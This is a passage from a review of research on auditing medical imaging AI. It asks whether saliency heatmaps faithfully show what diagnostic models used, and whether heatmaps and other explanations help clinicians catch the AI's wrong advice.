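4. **Testing:** examine individual errors, compare subgroups, and try inputs chosen to make the tool fail.
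5. **Reflection:** decide whether to keep the tool, restrict it, change it or withdraw it, and plan the next audit.

In one such audit, Oakden-Rayner and colleagues tested a model that detects hip fractures. Its overall error rate was 2.5%. When the auditors examined the errors one by one, they noticed many patients with abnormal bones or joints, such as those caused by Paget's disease. They labelled all such cases in the test data and found an error rate of 50% among them. A trial that reported only the average would have missed this, but a hospital that knows about it can tell clinicians to disregard the tool for those patients.

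Subgroup results can also expose the chest-tube shortcut in pneumothorax models. Liu and colleagues reproduce results for one model with an AUC of 0.87 overall, 0.94 on films that showed a chest tube and 0.77 on films without one. If the release file in the invented lawsuit contained a figure like this, the hospital would face the awkward question of whether anyone had told the emergency physicians.

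Liu and colleagues warn that subgroup results often rest on few cases, so an auditor should treat them as tentative until a larger sample confirms them. Grote praises the method but objects that it concentrates on the model's errors and neglects those that arise when clinicians use the model. The method does consider how people use the tool, but it mostly tests the model. A log of what the tool displayed and how clinicians responded would help fill this gap by showing, for example, that night staff accept nearly every flag.

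### Privacy, secrecy and staff time

The log used to resolve a dispute also links a patient's image to a diagnosis and to everything the clinician did with it. A hospital can reduce the privacy risk by keeping the images and sharing only their hashes with outside auditors. This protects an X-ray, which nobody could guess pixel by pixel, but not a name and date of birth, because an attacker can hash millions of likely combinations and look for a match. Clinicians may also object to a system that times how long they look at each film, especially if they already fear that an AI's output could be used against them in court.

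Manufacturers also have secrets to protect. Liu and colleagues say that auditors can rarely see a model's code and parameters, but that most of the benefit comes from running new cases through it. They also consider access to the full training data a low priority, since errors on training films often have little to do with errors in use. A datasheet is usually enough, and they think developers should be able to supply one easily. The hospital then has to trust the developer that the datasheet is accurate. Hashes partly solve this problem, because a developer can publish the hash of a secret dataset, and a regulator who later inspects the files can confirm that they are the same ones.

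Staff time may be the largest cost of auditing. Hospitals don't routinely establish the true diagnosis for every patient, so auditors often have to label cases themselves, as they did for the abnormal hips. Auditing also requires knowledge of medicine, statistics and computing, a combination that Liu and colleagues say standard medical training doesn't provide. The Royal Australian and New Zealand College of Radiologists recommends that each imaging department appoint a radiologist to audit its AI tools regularly, but few people have the right training.

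Automation reduces some of this effort. The software by Kalokyri and colleagues collects records as developers work, and to limit storage it should keep details only of the model they choose, not of every training run. But then an auditor can't tell whether the developers tried 5 versions or 500. If they chose the version with the best test results, its score is much more likely to be due to luck if they tried 500.

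## Do saliency maps show what the model used?

Ghassemi and other critics fear that heatmaps make clinicians trust a tool too much. There would be less reason to worry if the maps reliably marked the parts of a film that produced the result, since clinicians would then at least be trusting accurate information. Researchers have tested whether the maps do this in several ways since 2018. Their tests address two questions, and a map can do well on one and badly on the other.

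### Faithful maps and well-placed maps

A saliency map is faithful if it reflects what the model computed, and it can mark the disease accurately without being faithful. *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations* (2026), a study of breast MRI, warns that a heatmap may overlap a lesion because of the structure of the image or the way the software prepared it, even if the model used something else.

Suppose a film shows a pneumothorax, visible as a rim of air at the top of the lung, and a chest tube lower down.

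| The model used | The map marks | Faithful? | On the disease? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The rim of air | The rim of air | Yes | Yes |
| The tube | The tube | Yes | No |
| The tube | The rim of air | No | Yes |
| The rim of air | The tube | No | No |

A model may detect pneumothorax from the chest tube used to treat it. If the saliency map marks the rim of air instead, an auditor may approve a model that misses new patients, who don't have a tube yet. A map that marks the tube is correct, but a test that compares it with a radiologist's outline of the pneumothorax will count it as a failure.

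Localisation is much easier to measure than faithfulness, because researchers can compare a saliency map with a radiologist's outline of a pneumothorax. They have no such outline of what the network used, so most tests of faithfulness are indirect.

### Scrambling the model

*Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) describes the best-known indirect test. Everything a network has learned is in its parameters, so a map that explains the trained network should change when random numbers replace them. The researchers randomised one layer after another, starting at the output, and recomputed the map each time. In a second test, they shuffled the labels of the training images, trained a network until it had memorised the shuffled labels, and compared its maps with those of a network trained on the correct labels.

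Grad-CAM and the plain gradient passed both tests on photographs, handwritten digits and pictures of clothing. Guided backpropagation, which discards negative gradients as it works back through the network, failed. Its maps hardly changed even when every layer was random. They looked much like the output of an edge detector, a simple program that traces sharp transitions in an image without using a trained model. On a chest X-ray, an edge detector would trace the ribs, the heart and the margins of the lungs, which are the areas a radiologist would expect a sound model to use.

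With Integrated Gradients, scrambling the top layers was enough to randomise which pixels counted for the result and which against, but a person looking at the map could still make out the bird in the photograph. The bird stayed visible because the method multiplies each pixel's average gradient by the pixel's difference from its baseline. For example, if two bright pixels differ from a black baseline by 200, two black pixels don't differ at all, and their gradients are random values of 0.3, −0.5, 0.7 and −0.2, their credits are 60, −100, 0 and 0. The bright object stands out even though the gradients are random.

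Passing the randomisation test is only weak evidence that a map is correct, since a map can change with the parameters and still mark the wrong region. Failing it may not be conclusive either. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) used images that each contained two objects, such as a digit and a shape, and trained one network to name the digit and another to name the shape. Guided backpropagation now passed the test, marking whichever object the network had learned to name. The result therefore depends partly on the images and the task.

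### Eight methods on chest X-rays

Arun, Gaw and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing the (Un)Trustworthiness of Saliency Maps for Localizing Abnormalities in Medical Imaging*, brought the test to radiology and added three others. They applied eight methods to networks that detect pneumothorax or pneumonia, and asked:

1. Does the map mark the finding?
2. Does it change when someone scrambles the network's parameters?
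3. Is it similar for two networks of the same design, trained from different random starting points?
4. Is it similar for two networks of different designs?

For the first test, they scored each map from 0 to 1, with high scores for maps that covered the finding and little else. They also scored a crude alternative, the average of all the radiologists' outlines in the development data. This average is the same blurred patch for every patient, regardless of what the patient's film shows.

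XRAI, a version of Integrated Gradients that works with whole regions, was the only method that beat the patch. It scored 0.224 against the patch's 0.142 for pneumothorax, and 0.519 against 0.465 for pneumonia. Networks that the researchers had trained specifically to locate the findings did better still, scoring 0.404 for pneumothorax and 0.596 for pneumonia.

| Method | Marked the finding better than the average patch | Changed with scrambled parameters: pneumothorax | Changed with scrambled parameters: pneumonia |
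|---|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient | No | No | Yes |
| SmoothGrad (averages maps of noisy copies) | No | No | Yes |
| Integrated Gradients | No | No | No |
| Smoothed Integrated Gradients | No | No | Yes |
| Grad-CAM | No | Yes | Yes |
| XRAI | Yes | No | No |
| Guided backpropagation | No | Yes | Yes |
| Guided Grad-CAM (combines the two methods) | No | Yes | Yes |

XRAI was the best at locating the disease, but its maps changed too little when the network had random weights. Grad-CAM's maps did depend on the network, but they located the disease no better than the average patch. A hospital that used only one of these tests to choose a method would have chosen one that failed the other test.

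Guided backpropagation passed this time, although it had failed in the earlier experiments. Arun and colleagues passed a method if the scrambled network's map resembled the original network's map less than two randomly chosen patients' maps resembled each other. Chest X-rays look much alike, so this may be an easy standard to meet.

Most methods did poorly on the other two tests. On a similarity scale from 0 to 1, pneumothorax maps from two networks of the same design scored between 0.18 (SmoothGrad) and 0.64 (XRAI), while those from two of the purpose-built locating networks scored 0.98. A retrained model could therefore produce quite different heatmaps for the same patient, even if its diagnoses hardly changed. The maps may still be faithful, because two networks can reach similar accuracy by using different evidence, and faithful maps of them should then differ.

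### Heatmaps against radiologists

Locating a finding is hard for people too, so a fair test of saliency maps should compare them with radiologists. In 2022 a Stanford team published such a comparison, along with CheXlocalize, a collection of X-rays with the findings outlined. The team tested seven methods: Grad-CAM, Grad-CAM++, Integrated Gradients, Eigen-CAM, DeepLIFT, layer-wise relevance propagation and occlusion.

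Two radiologists outlined ten kinds of finding on a test set of 668 films, and the team took their outlines as the truth. Three other radiologists, who knew which findings were present, outlined them again and also marked the single most representative point of each. The team then scored the heatmaps and the second group of radiologists in two ways. The hit rate is the share of cases in which the marked point, or the hottest point of the heatmap, falls inside the true outline. Overlap is stricter:

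overlap = area inside both outlines ÷ area inside either outline

If the true outline covers 100 squares, the heatmap covers 200 and they share 60, the overlap is 60 ÷ 240, or 0.25.

All seven methods did worse than the radiologists. Grad-CAM was generally the best, but averaged over the ten findings, its overlap was 24% lower than theirs and its hit rate 29% lower. The gap was widest for lung lesions, where its overlap was 76% lower and its hit rate 66% lower. Grad-CAM did better than the radiologists on overlap, but not on hit rate, for two findings with vague borders, consolidation and atelectasis (partly collapsed lung). The radiologists' own overlap was highest for enlarged hearts, at only 0.72.

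Overlap depended heavily on the size and shape of the finding. In a regression, estimated overlap was 0.57 higher for the largest examples of a finding than for the smallest, 0.42 lower for the most elongated than for the least, and 0.26 lower for the most irregular than for the least. The maps are therefore least precise for the findings that a radiologist is most likely to overlook. Grad-CAM's coarse grid is a likely reason, because a small nodule can fit inside a single cell.

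The results for tubes, pacemakers and other devices show how hard it is to interpret a low score. The model detected devices almost perfectly, with an AUC of 0.969, but the hottest point of its heatmap landed on the device only 36% of the time. The model may have used the device and the map failed to show it, or the map may have been right and the model had learned some other sign of a patient ill enough to need a device. The Stanford team concedes that its scores can't separate these explanations. The scores are good evidence against using a heatmap to find the disease, but much weaker evidence that heatmaps misrepresent what the model used.

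### Newer models

The networks in these tests use designs from 2017 or earlier. Many newer models are transformers, which divide the image into patches and compute how each patch relates to the others. *Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?* (Chapagai, Gurtatta and Cambria, 2026) compares one network of each type, both trained on NIH films and tested on the CheXlocalize benchmark. Grad-CAM's hottest point fell inside the outline for 57.5% of findings with the older design and 38.1% with the transformer, compared with 88.8% for radiologists. Both networks' maps changed completely when the researchers scrambled the output layer, so Grad-CAM again passed the randomisation test even though it often missed the disease.

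The transformer's figure may be low partly because Grad-CAM was designed for the older kind of network. Some researchers prefer to display the transformer's attention, the weights it uses to combine the patches. In *Medical slice transformer for improved diagnosis and explainability on 3D medical images*, a radiologist rated 150 Grad-CAM maps of an older network on three-dimensional scans. Only 37 marked the slice containing the lesion, and none pointed to the lesion's core. The researchers preferred their own transformer's attention maps, but locating the lesion better doesn't make a map more faithful to what the model used. *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations* reports that earlier work on explaining medical transformers had reached inconsistent results.

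Xiong, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Visual Attribution for Chest X-ray Reasoning in Large Vision Language Models*, avoided the Stanford team's problem. They asked six models that handle both images and text whether a film showed a given finding, and kept only the correct answers. Then they used an image editor to remove the finding from the region that experts had marked, and kept the cases in which the model changed its answer. Finally, they edited the rest of the film instead, and kept the cases in which the answer stayed the same. In the remaining cases, the model demonstrably depended on the marked region, so a saliency map that missed that region misrepresented what the model had used.

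Only a small share of cases passed these checks (2.3% for one general-purpose model), but that left the researchers with 3,940. None of the 11 existing methods was reliable. On Vietnamese films, one covered the whole region, but only because it marked most of the image, and just 8% of the marked area was in the region. Grad-CAM's average overlap was 0.34 on one collection of films and 0.09 on another.

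The researchers' own method, MedFocus, blacks out one part of the anatomy at a time, such as the heart or the left lung, and identifies the part whose removal most reduces the probability of the model's answer. Its overlap averaged 0.38, compared with 0.26 for the best of three existing methods that the researchers had tuned for the task. This is the most direct evidence that common heatmaps can misrepresent what a model used. But the checks covered only correct answers based on the right region, so they excluded the cases where clinicians most need an accurate map, when the model is wrong or has used a shortcut.

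### Convincing maps on wrong results

If wrong results usually came with odd-looking maps, clinicians could use the maps to catch errors even without knowing whether the maps were faithful. Zain, Mahamud and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Do deep chest X-ray classifiers explain where they look?* by auditing 1,528 Integrated Gradients maps from three models. The X-rays came from VinDr-CXR, a Vietnamese collection in which several radiologists had drawn boxes around the findings.

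Even when a model was right, at most 15% of the heat fell inside the radiologists' boxes. When a model named the wrong disease, its map still tended to mark something abnormal, more than chance would explain. A radiologist could easily take this as support for the wrong label. One model's maps highlighted 51% of the findings that the model missed, including every missed case of an enlarged heart. A display that hides results below the threshold would not show those maps.

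One of the three models, a DenseNet-121, narrowly failed the randomisation test, so its maps are weaker evidence. The audit also left out pneumothorax, consolidation and atelectasis, and used films from a single collection.

Chapagai and colleagues looked for the same problem at three sites, using more than 300,000 decisions per model. Between 47% and 66% of the flags were wrong, depending on the model and site. For each flag, they measured how strongly the heat concentrated on the chest rather than on the shoulders, the background or the text at the edge of the film. They calculated the chance that a correct flag had a more concentrated map than a wrong one, where 0.5 means the map does not help tell them apart. At the training hospital, the result was 0.48 for the older design and 0.52 for the transformer. Each model's own confidence distinguished correct flags from wrong ones better, at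 0.65 and 0.66.

In Vietnam the older design's maps became somewhat informative, at 0.62, but this worsened the performance of an error detector that the researchers had tuned at the training hospital. At that hospital, among flags of similar confidence, those with more concentrated maps had been wrong slightly more often, so the detector counted a well-placed map as evidence of an error. Across all the sites, adding the map to the confidence score could have improved error detection by at most 0.011.

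The mathematics of the older design makes this less surprising. Before Grad-CAM removes the negative values, its map obeys

sum of the map over all cells = number of cells × (raw score − a constant)

The map spreads the score over the film, so a wrongly high score must appear as strong evidence somewhere on the map. In these films, that evidence was usually in the chest, as it is when the score is right. However, the measure was coarse. It counted heat over a nipple shadow as heat on the chest, while a radiologist would notice that the heat was over a nipple shadow.

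*The Association Between Heatmap Position and the Diagnostic Accuracy of Artificial Intelligence* (Thijssen, Dehghani and colleagues, 2025) tested four algorithms that classified polyps as benign or premalignant, using 2,133 colonoscopy images of 376 polyps. For all four, the diagnosis was more likely to be right when a larger share of the heatmap lay on the polyp. Each extra percentage point was associated with 1.3% to 3.9% higher odds of a correct diagnosis, depending on the algorithm. If a diagnosis with a poorly placed heatmap has a 75% chance of being right, having another 20 percentage points of the heatmap on the polyp corresponds to a chance of 80% with the weakest association and 87% with the strongest. The proportion of the polyp that the heatmap covered had no consistent relation to accuracy.

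The algorithms were poor, with accuracies of 65% to 79%. About 93% of the polyps were premalignant, so calling every polyp premalignant would have been more accurate than using any of the algorithms. Thijssen and colleagues warn that the association may not hold for better algorithms. Still, the finding is plausible and doesn't contradict the X-ray results. An algorithm that classifies a polyp from the bowel wall beside it is using the wrong part of the image, while almost any error on a chest X-ray involves something in the chest. The researchers suggest that an endoscopist can also move the camera and try again, but they didn't test whether this improves the diagnosis.

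### What the maps are still good for

Even a coarse heatmap may direct a radiologist to the correct side of the chest, and a developer can notice a shortcut without a precise one. In *Multi-centre benchmarking of deep learning models for COVID-19 detection in chest x-rays*, for example, maps of correct COVID-19 results marked the lower lungs and the edges of the heart, but some also marked monitor wires, breathing tubes and writing on the film.

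Developers have good reason to use saliency maps, provided they treat a suspicious map as a lead to test. The study says only that the highlighted marks possibly reflect shortcuts. DeGrave and colleagues confirmed their suspected shortcuts by editing the films.

Maps that highlight only the expected regions are much weaker evidence. *A spatial correlation-guided deep fusion framework for multimodal lung cancer classification* presents Grad-CAM maps for 15 test cases and concludes that the model's 98% accuracy comes from medically relevant features rather than spurious ones, but 15 maps can't establish that. Zech and colleagues found that most regions of an X-ray were enough to identify the hospital it came from. A model can therefore learn a shortcut from the lungs themselves, and a faithful map would look reassuring because it would highlight the lungs.

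The evidence supports using heatmaps to direct attention mainly to large findings. Grad-CAM's hottest point fell inside the radiologists' box for 96% of enlarged hearts on the NIH films that Chapagai and colleagues used, but few radiologists need help finding the heart. On their Vietnamese films, it did so for only 5% of cases of pleural thickening, a narrow band along the chest wall. For smaller findings, Arun and colleagues recommend a network trained on radiologists' outlines, which located both pneumothorax and pneumonia better than any heatmap. However, if a separate model produced the score, the network's outlines are not evidence of what that model used.

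## Do heatmaps help clinicians catch the AI's errors?

A heatmap that marks the wrong part of a film could still help if it made a radiologist look again before accepting the AI's flag. Tests of the maps alone can't show whether this happens. Researchers have to give clinicians AI advice with and without a heatmap, make some of the advice wrong, and report results separately for cases where the advice was right and cases where it was wrong.

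A heatmap helps clinicians catch the AI's errors only if they perform better with it when the AI's advice is wrong and not much worse when the advice is right.

Two common experimental designs can't show whether heatmaps help clinicians catch the AI's errors. Some experiments use only correct advice. Others compare explained advice with no AI at all, so they can't separate the heatmap's effect from the prediction's.

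### Models biased on purpose

American regulators have asked developers to make a model's logic as transparent as possible, partly in the hope that clinicians will then spot its mistakes. In *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*, Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2023) tested whether they do, using 457 clinicians in 13 US states. The participants were hospital physicians, nurse practitioners and physician assistants, not radiologists.

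The clinicians read vignettes about patients with acute respiratory failure that included symptoms, examination findings, laboratory results and a chest X-ray. For each patient, they judged how likely it was that pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease (COPD) was a cause. Two vignettes had no AI predictions, to establish a baseline. Six had predictions, three from a standard model and three from a model the researchers had deliberately biased. The researchers randomly assigned 231 clinicians to see the predictions alone and 226 to see them with heatmaps.

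One biased model rated pneumonia highly likely in patients aged 80 or over. Another always predicted heart failure in patients with a body mass index of 30 or more, according to a copy of the trial's registration on the website Syfrah. Clinicians who saw that model still got standard predictions for the other two diagnoses.

| What clinicians saw | Accuracy | Change from baseline, in percentage points (95% confidence interval) |
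|---|---|---|
| No AI | 73.0% | – |
| Standard model | 75.9% | +2.9 (0.5 to 5.2) |
| Standard model and heatmap | 77.4% | +4.4 (2.0 to 6.9) |
| Biased model | 61.7% | −11.3 (−15.5 to −7.2) |
| Biased model and heatmap | 63.9% | −9.1 (−13.2 to −4.9) |

With the biased models, clinicians who had heatmaps did 2.3 points better than those who didn't, but the confidence interval runs from −2.7 to 7.2, so the heatmaps may have done slight harm or a fair amount of good. Jabbour and colleagues conclude that the heatmaps did not mitigate the damage, which is a little too strong given the interval. Even a gain of 7.2 points, though, would not make up for a loss of 11.3. Accuracy covers all three diagnoses, but the bias affected only one, so the loss on that diagnosis was probably larger than the figure in the table.

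With the standard model, heatmaps added 1.5 points. The two intervals overlap so much that this could easily be chance.

### Why the odd heatmaps didn't help

The University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* describes how researchers trained one "pneumonia" model to predict age. In a patient without pneumonia, the model's heatmap highlighted the collar bones, chest bones and vertebrae, because low bone density is a sign of age. The heatmap should have been easy to distrust because these regions are outside the lungs, but some clinicians still diagnosed pneumonia.

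Sarah Jabbour explains that a clinician "has to understand what the explanation is communicating and the explanation itself". The clinician has to know that the colours mark what influenced the score, not where the disease is. She also has to notice that collar bones have no bearing on pneumonia, which is easy. Then she has to conclude that the score is worthless, although she could just as reasonably conclude that the heatmap is crude. Experienced users have a reason to prefer the second conclusion, since real heatmaps often miss the disease when the model is right.

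A heatmap that highlights the spine is a good reason to ignore the AI, but the clinician still has to work out for herself why the patient can't breathe. Without AI, the participants were wrong in about a quarter of their judgements, so many of them can't have had a firm view to weigh against the AI's score.

Clinicians may also not consult explanations when they most need them. In *Eye tracking insights into physician behaviour*, Nagendran, Festor and colleagues (2024) put eye-tracking glasses on 19 intensive care physicians in a simulated ward. The physicians chose doses of intravenous fluid and a drug that raises blood pressure for a mannequin with sepsis. They then saw an AI recommendation, sometimes deliberately unsafe, next to four explanations, and could revise the doses.

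Physicians made an average of 962 fixations (moments when the gaze rests on one spot) on the screen with the AI's output when the advice was unsafe and 704 when it was safe. Almost all of the extra fixations were on the recommendation. Individual explanations averaged 94 fixations for unsafe advice and 75 for safe advice, but 19 participants are too few to interpret that difference. The physicians seem to have noticed that something was wrong, but there is no clear sign that they turned to the explanations to find out what. How much they looked at an explanation was unrelated to how useful they said it was.

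Ud Din and colleagues cite this experiment as evidence about saliency explanations, but it tested no heatmaps; its explanations included similar training cases and predicted mortality. It is better evidence about how physicians detect bad advice. In another simulation, reported in *Safety of human-AI cooperative decision-making within intensive care*, physicians stopped unsafe recommendations more often than safe ones, though not every time, and again paid no more attention to the explanations when the advice was unsafe. Perhaps they caught the errors by comparing the advice with their own view of the patient. If radiologists work in the same way, a heatmap helps them catch an error only if it makes them look at the film again. *Eye-Tracking Evidence That Verifiable Explanations Support Visual Evidence Checking* reports that explanations can support such checking on chest X-rays if readers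 can verify them, but looking again doesn't guarantee a better diagnosis.

### Arrows and annotated scans

The results are more encouraging when the advice is right. In *Non-task expert physicians benefit from correct explainable AI advice when reviewing X-rays*, Gaube, Suresh and colleagues (2023) recruited 106 radiologists and 117 physicians in internal or emergency medicine from the United States and Canada. Each participant diagnosed eight patients using chest X-rays, written findings and a suggested diagnosis. For half the patients, arrows on the X-ray pointed to the area that supported the suggested diagnosis. A senior radiologist had written all the advice and drawn the arrows, but some participants believed that the advice came from an AI. The others believed that it came from an experienced radiologist.

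The researchers could analyse six of the eight cases. Arrows raised the non-radiologists' accuracy by 5.7 percentage points. The radiologists improved by 3.4 points, which could be chance, but arrows seemed to help them too on the hardest film. Non-radiologists who saw arrows and thought the advice came from an AI were right 86.8% of the time. Radiologists who saw no arrows and thought the advice came from a colleague did only slightly better, at 88.0%. This matters in practice because emergency physicians often have to read X-rays at night without a radiologist.

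But all of the advice was correct, and the researchers counted an answer as accurate whenever it matched the advice, so the experiment couldn't distinguish accuracy from compliance. Arrows that made people agree with any suggestion, right or wrong, would have produced the same improvement. The researchers expect that participants would have followed wrong advice too, because physicians in their earlier experiment with the same films often did. The arrows therefore reduced underreliance, but their effect on overreliance is unknown.

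*Underreliance Harms Human-AI Collaboration More Than Overreliance in Medical Imaging* (Gaube, Jussupow and colleagues, 2024) describes a later trial, led by the same first author, in which some of the AI's advice was wrong. In the trial, 125 people looked for bleeding inside the skull on 50 head CT scans. Each person read every scan in three separate sessions, once without AI, once with a plain prediction, and once with a prediction and an annotated scan. *The Lancet Digital Health* published the trial in 2026. *Explainable AI Improves Diagnostic Accuracy in Brain Scans* (Yesil, 2026) reports that 50 of the participants were radiologists and 75 were novices (other physicians and medical trainees), and that the advice was right for 80% of the scans.

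Rejecting correct advice reduced performance more than following wrong advice did, and it happened mostly when readers were very unsure. Annotations made this less common and improved performance, particularly on difficult scans that showed a bleed.

Yesil reports an odds ratio of 1.84 for accuracy with annotated AI advice compared with no AI, counting only scans on which the advice was right. For a reader who is right 80% of the time without AI, the odds of being right would rise from 4:1 to about 7.4:1, or 88% accuracy. That would be a large gain, but a plain prediction might have achieved most of it, so the comparison doesn't show how much the annotation added.

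Comparing annotated advice with plain advice isolates the effect of the annotations. The only figure Yesil's summary gives for this comparison is that readers rated annotated advice 0.12 points more useful. The trial's abstract gives the direction of the effect on performance but not its size. Neither account reports that annotations reduced overreliance, and the researchers call for remedies beyond current explanation methods. Readers with correct annotated advice were 1.8 seconds faster per scan than readers without AI, but the difference was not statistically significant.

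### Which mistake costs more

Other research also suggests that clinicians reject too much good advice. *Calibrating Reliance* describes simulations with more than 300 medical professionals in six diagnostic settings, including spinal X-rays and knee MRI. The participants first decided alone and then saw the AI's advice, which raised their accuracy by only 2 percentage points. They rejected good advice more often than they accepted bad advice, and rejecting good advice had worse effects.

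This seems to conflict with experiments such as that of Dratsch and colleagues, where wrong suggestions made radiologists much less accurate. Much of the conflict may come from how often the researchers made the AI wrong. *The impact of AI suggestions on radiologists’ decisions* (Rezazade Mehrizi, Mol and colleagues, 2023) provides figures for working this out.

In the study, 92 radiologists gave a BI-RADS category to each breast on 15 mammograms, making 30 decisions per person. Eight of the 30 AI suggestions were wrong by one or two categories. The radiologists were right in 78% of decisions when the suggestion was right and 28% when it was wrong. The table applies the corresponding error rates, 22% and 72%, to tools that make fewer mistakes.

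| Wrong suggestions out of 30 | Expected errors where the suggestion was right | Expected errors where the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 8 (27%, as in this experiment) | 4.8 | 5.8 |
| 6 (20%, as in the head CT trial) | 5.3 | 4.3 |
| 3 (10%) | 5.9 | 2.2 |

The radiologists behave identically in every row, but most of their errors follow wrong advice in the first row and right advice in the other two. The balance shifts when about 23% of the suggestions are wrong. The radiologists would have made some of these errors without any AI, so not all of them are errors of reliance. A finding that underreliance does more harm than overreliance therefore depends partly on how often the AI is wrong in the test cases.

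In a hospital, a diagnostic tool can be right about most films even when half or more of its flags are false alarms. Overreliance may therefore be the greater risk when a clinician is deciding about a flagged film, even if underreliance causes more errors across all films. Counting errors also gives a missed brain bleed the same weight as a false alarm.

Rezazade Mehrizi and colleagues also tested heatmaps, using three groups of radiologists. The first could see only the AI suggestion, the second could also open a heatmap, and the third could open both a heatmap and a chart of the features said to have influenced the result. Diagnostic errors didn't differ significantly between the groups, even though the radiologists who had heatmaps opened them in 83% of cases, often before looking at the suggestion. The third group rarely looked at the chart.

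Ud Din and colleagues cite this as the largest experiment of its kind that they found, with 2,760 decisions. But only three of its seven groups help answer the question. The other four had the same explanations and differed in whether they had watched a video about the strengths or weaknesses of AI. If the groups were equal in size, each had about 13 radiologists, so the experiment could easily have missed a modest benefit. The task was also a hard one for heatmaps to help with, because if the AI puts a real lesion one category too high, a map showing where the lesion is won't necessarily reveal the mistake.

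### Fifty-one studies, six tests of safety

The review by Ud Din and colleagues shows that researchers have seldom tested whether explanations protect clinicians from errors. For each of three outcomes, the table shows how many of the review's 51 studies measured the outcome directly and reported a better or worse result.

| Outcome | Studies | Better | Mixed | No change | Worse |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
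| Trust or confidence | 33 | 24 | 7 | 1 | 1 |
| Diagnostic decisions | 34 | 23 | 6 | 4 | 1 |
| Protection against wrong advice | 6 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 2 |

Explanations increased trust in 73% of the studies that measured it, but protected clinicians from the AI's errors in only two of six studies. Those two successes came from a system that showed similar past cases and one that gave evidence for and against the diagnosis, not from ordinary heatmaps.

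In one experiment, ten clinicians accepted 86% of the AI's predictions, even though the researchers had deliberately included wrong ones. In another, 28 clinicians assessing breast cancer did worse as the display became more detailed, progressing from the AI's confidence to maps of the tumour's location. In an orthopaedic experiment, 16 readers were no more accurate with colour-coded saliency maps than with the predictions alone.

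Six studies are too few to support a success rate. The larger counts also need careful interpretation because they weight every study equally, whether it had 4 readers or 100. The median study had ten readers, and the reviewers rated about 60% of the studies at high risk of bias.

A more serious problem is that some of the gains in diagnosis came from the AI, not from the explanation. One of the review's positive examples is an experiment by Jin and colleagues, in which 35 neurosurgeons graded brain tumours on 25 MRI scans. Their accuracy was 82.5% without AI, 87.7% with the AI's prediction alone, and 88.5% with the prediction and a SmoothGrad saliency map. The 0.8 percentage points added by the map, or about seven of the 875 readings, were not statistically significant, and 31% of the decisions that neurosurgeons changed because of the map were wrong. The experiment therefore shows a benefit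 from the AI's prediction but almost none from the heatmap. Ud Din and colleagues acknowledge this later in the review, where they use the same experiment to question the value of saliency maps.

They also give weight to a study by Carlile and colleagues, who put an AI tool with Grad-CAM heatmaps into routine use in an emergency department during the COVID-19 pandemic. The 45 physicians didn't change their diagnoses in response to it. This is a reason not to assume that a tool will matter in practice, but it doesn't show what effect heatmaps have, because physicians who disregard both the score and the heatmap are unaffected by the tool's advice, whether it is right or wrong.

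The reviewers call this the only real-time deployment in the literature they examined, but they also classify four studies as taking place in real or nearly real clinical settings. In one of these, conducted at three centres, explanations accompanied a clear improvement in grading narrowed neck arteries. The few studies from practice therefore show mixed results.

### Expertise, and who drew the map

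Expertise explains some of the disagreement. The arrows on chest X-rays helped non-radiologists more than radiologists, perhaps because a radiologist who reads "right-sided pneumothorax" already knows where to look. Similarly, *The Impact of Expectation Management and Model Transparency on Radiologists' Trust* reports that radiologists reading lung CT scans revised their estimate of malignancy in 32 of 140 assessments after seeing the AI's output, but that the type of output made no significant difference. HospiMedica's *New Study Highlights Benefits and Risks of AI Explanations in Clinical Diagnosis* (2026) describes MIT research on skin disease in which both the benefits and the risks of explanations varied with the user's expertise.

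However, expertise mainly explains who benefits from correct advice. It doesn't explain why clinicians miss the AI's errors, because wrong advice misled both the hospital clinicians in Jabbour's study and the radiologists in Rezazade Mehrizi's, and heatmaps did not clearly help either group. Non-radiologists have the most to gain from a correct arrow, but they are also the least able to recognise when an arrow is wrong.

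Who or what made the marks probably matters more than the experiments' titles suggest. A radiologist drew the arrows that helped the non-radiologists, and put them in the right place. Software-generated heatmaps are much less precise, particularly for small findings. The gains with maps from real models were correspondingly small, at 0.8 points for the neurosurgeons and 1.5 for Jabbour's clinicians, neither clearly different from zero. The 5.7-point gain from arrows is better treated as an estimate of how much good marks could help than of how much Grad-CAM will.

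When Jabbour and colleagues showed clinicians heatmaps from real models with a glaring fault, the heatmaps prevented less than half of the drop in accuracy caused by the models' bias. Testing real heatmaps matters because hand-drawn ones, like those in the mammography study, could make heatmaps look less useful against wrong advice than they are. The radiologist who drew the mammography heatmaps marked the tissue most likely to look suspicious, so they would seldom have alarmed a reader. A real heatmap sometimes highlights a metal token or a collar bone, which an attentive clinician could take as a warning.

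Ordinary errors should be harder to catch, because Chapagai and colleagues found that heatmaps on chest X-rays usually highlight the chest whether the AI's flag is right or wrong. AuntMinnieEurope's *AI can mislead radiologists* reports on a mammography experiment by Pesapane and colleagues that used Grad-CAM heatmaps. According to the article's headline, AI can make an error more persuasive. The article also describes transparency as necessary but not sufficient.

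A hospital could run a more relevant test with films from its own archive. Its clinicians would read a mix of films that its tool had got right and wrong, in roughly the proportion seen in daily use, with the heatmap on or off. The test would need many films to include enough errors, and each film would need a confirmed diagnosis.

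## Do written, example-based or concept-based explanations do better?

A hospital testing its own films could also replace the heatmap with a written reason, a typical case or a list of signs. These give a clinician something more specific to check, which might help her catch errors but might also make a wrong answer more convincing.

### A box or a typical example

In a 2024 experiment, 220 American physicians, 132 of them radiologists, diagnosed eight chest X-rays each with help from a simulated AI tool called ChestAId. Some saw a local explanation, which was a box on the patient's X-ray around the region that supported the suggested diagnosis. The others saw a global explanation, which was a typical X-ray of the suggested disease beside the patient's, with a note that the tool had found them similar. Radiologists had prepared all the advice, boxes and examples. Each physician got six correct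 suggestions and two wrong ones.

| Explanation | Correct when the advice was right | Correct when the advice was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Box on the patient's film | 92.8% | 23.6% |
| Typical example | 85.3% | 26.1% |

Boxes were clearly better than examples when the advice was right. The small advantage for examples when the advice was wrong could easily be chance, since it is based on only 429 readings. Six in eight suggestions were right, so overall accuracy works out at 75.5% with boxes and 70.5% with examples.

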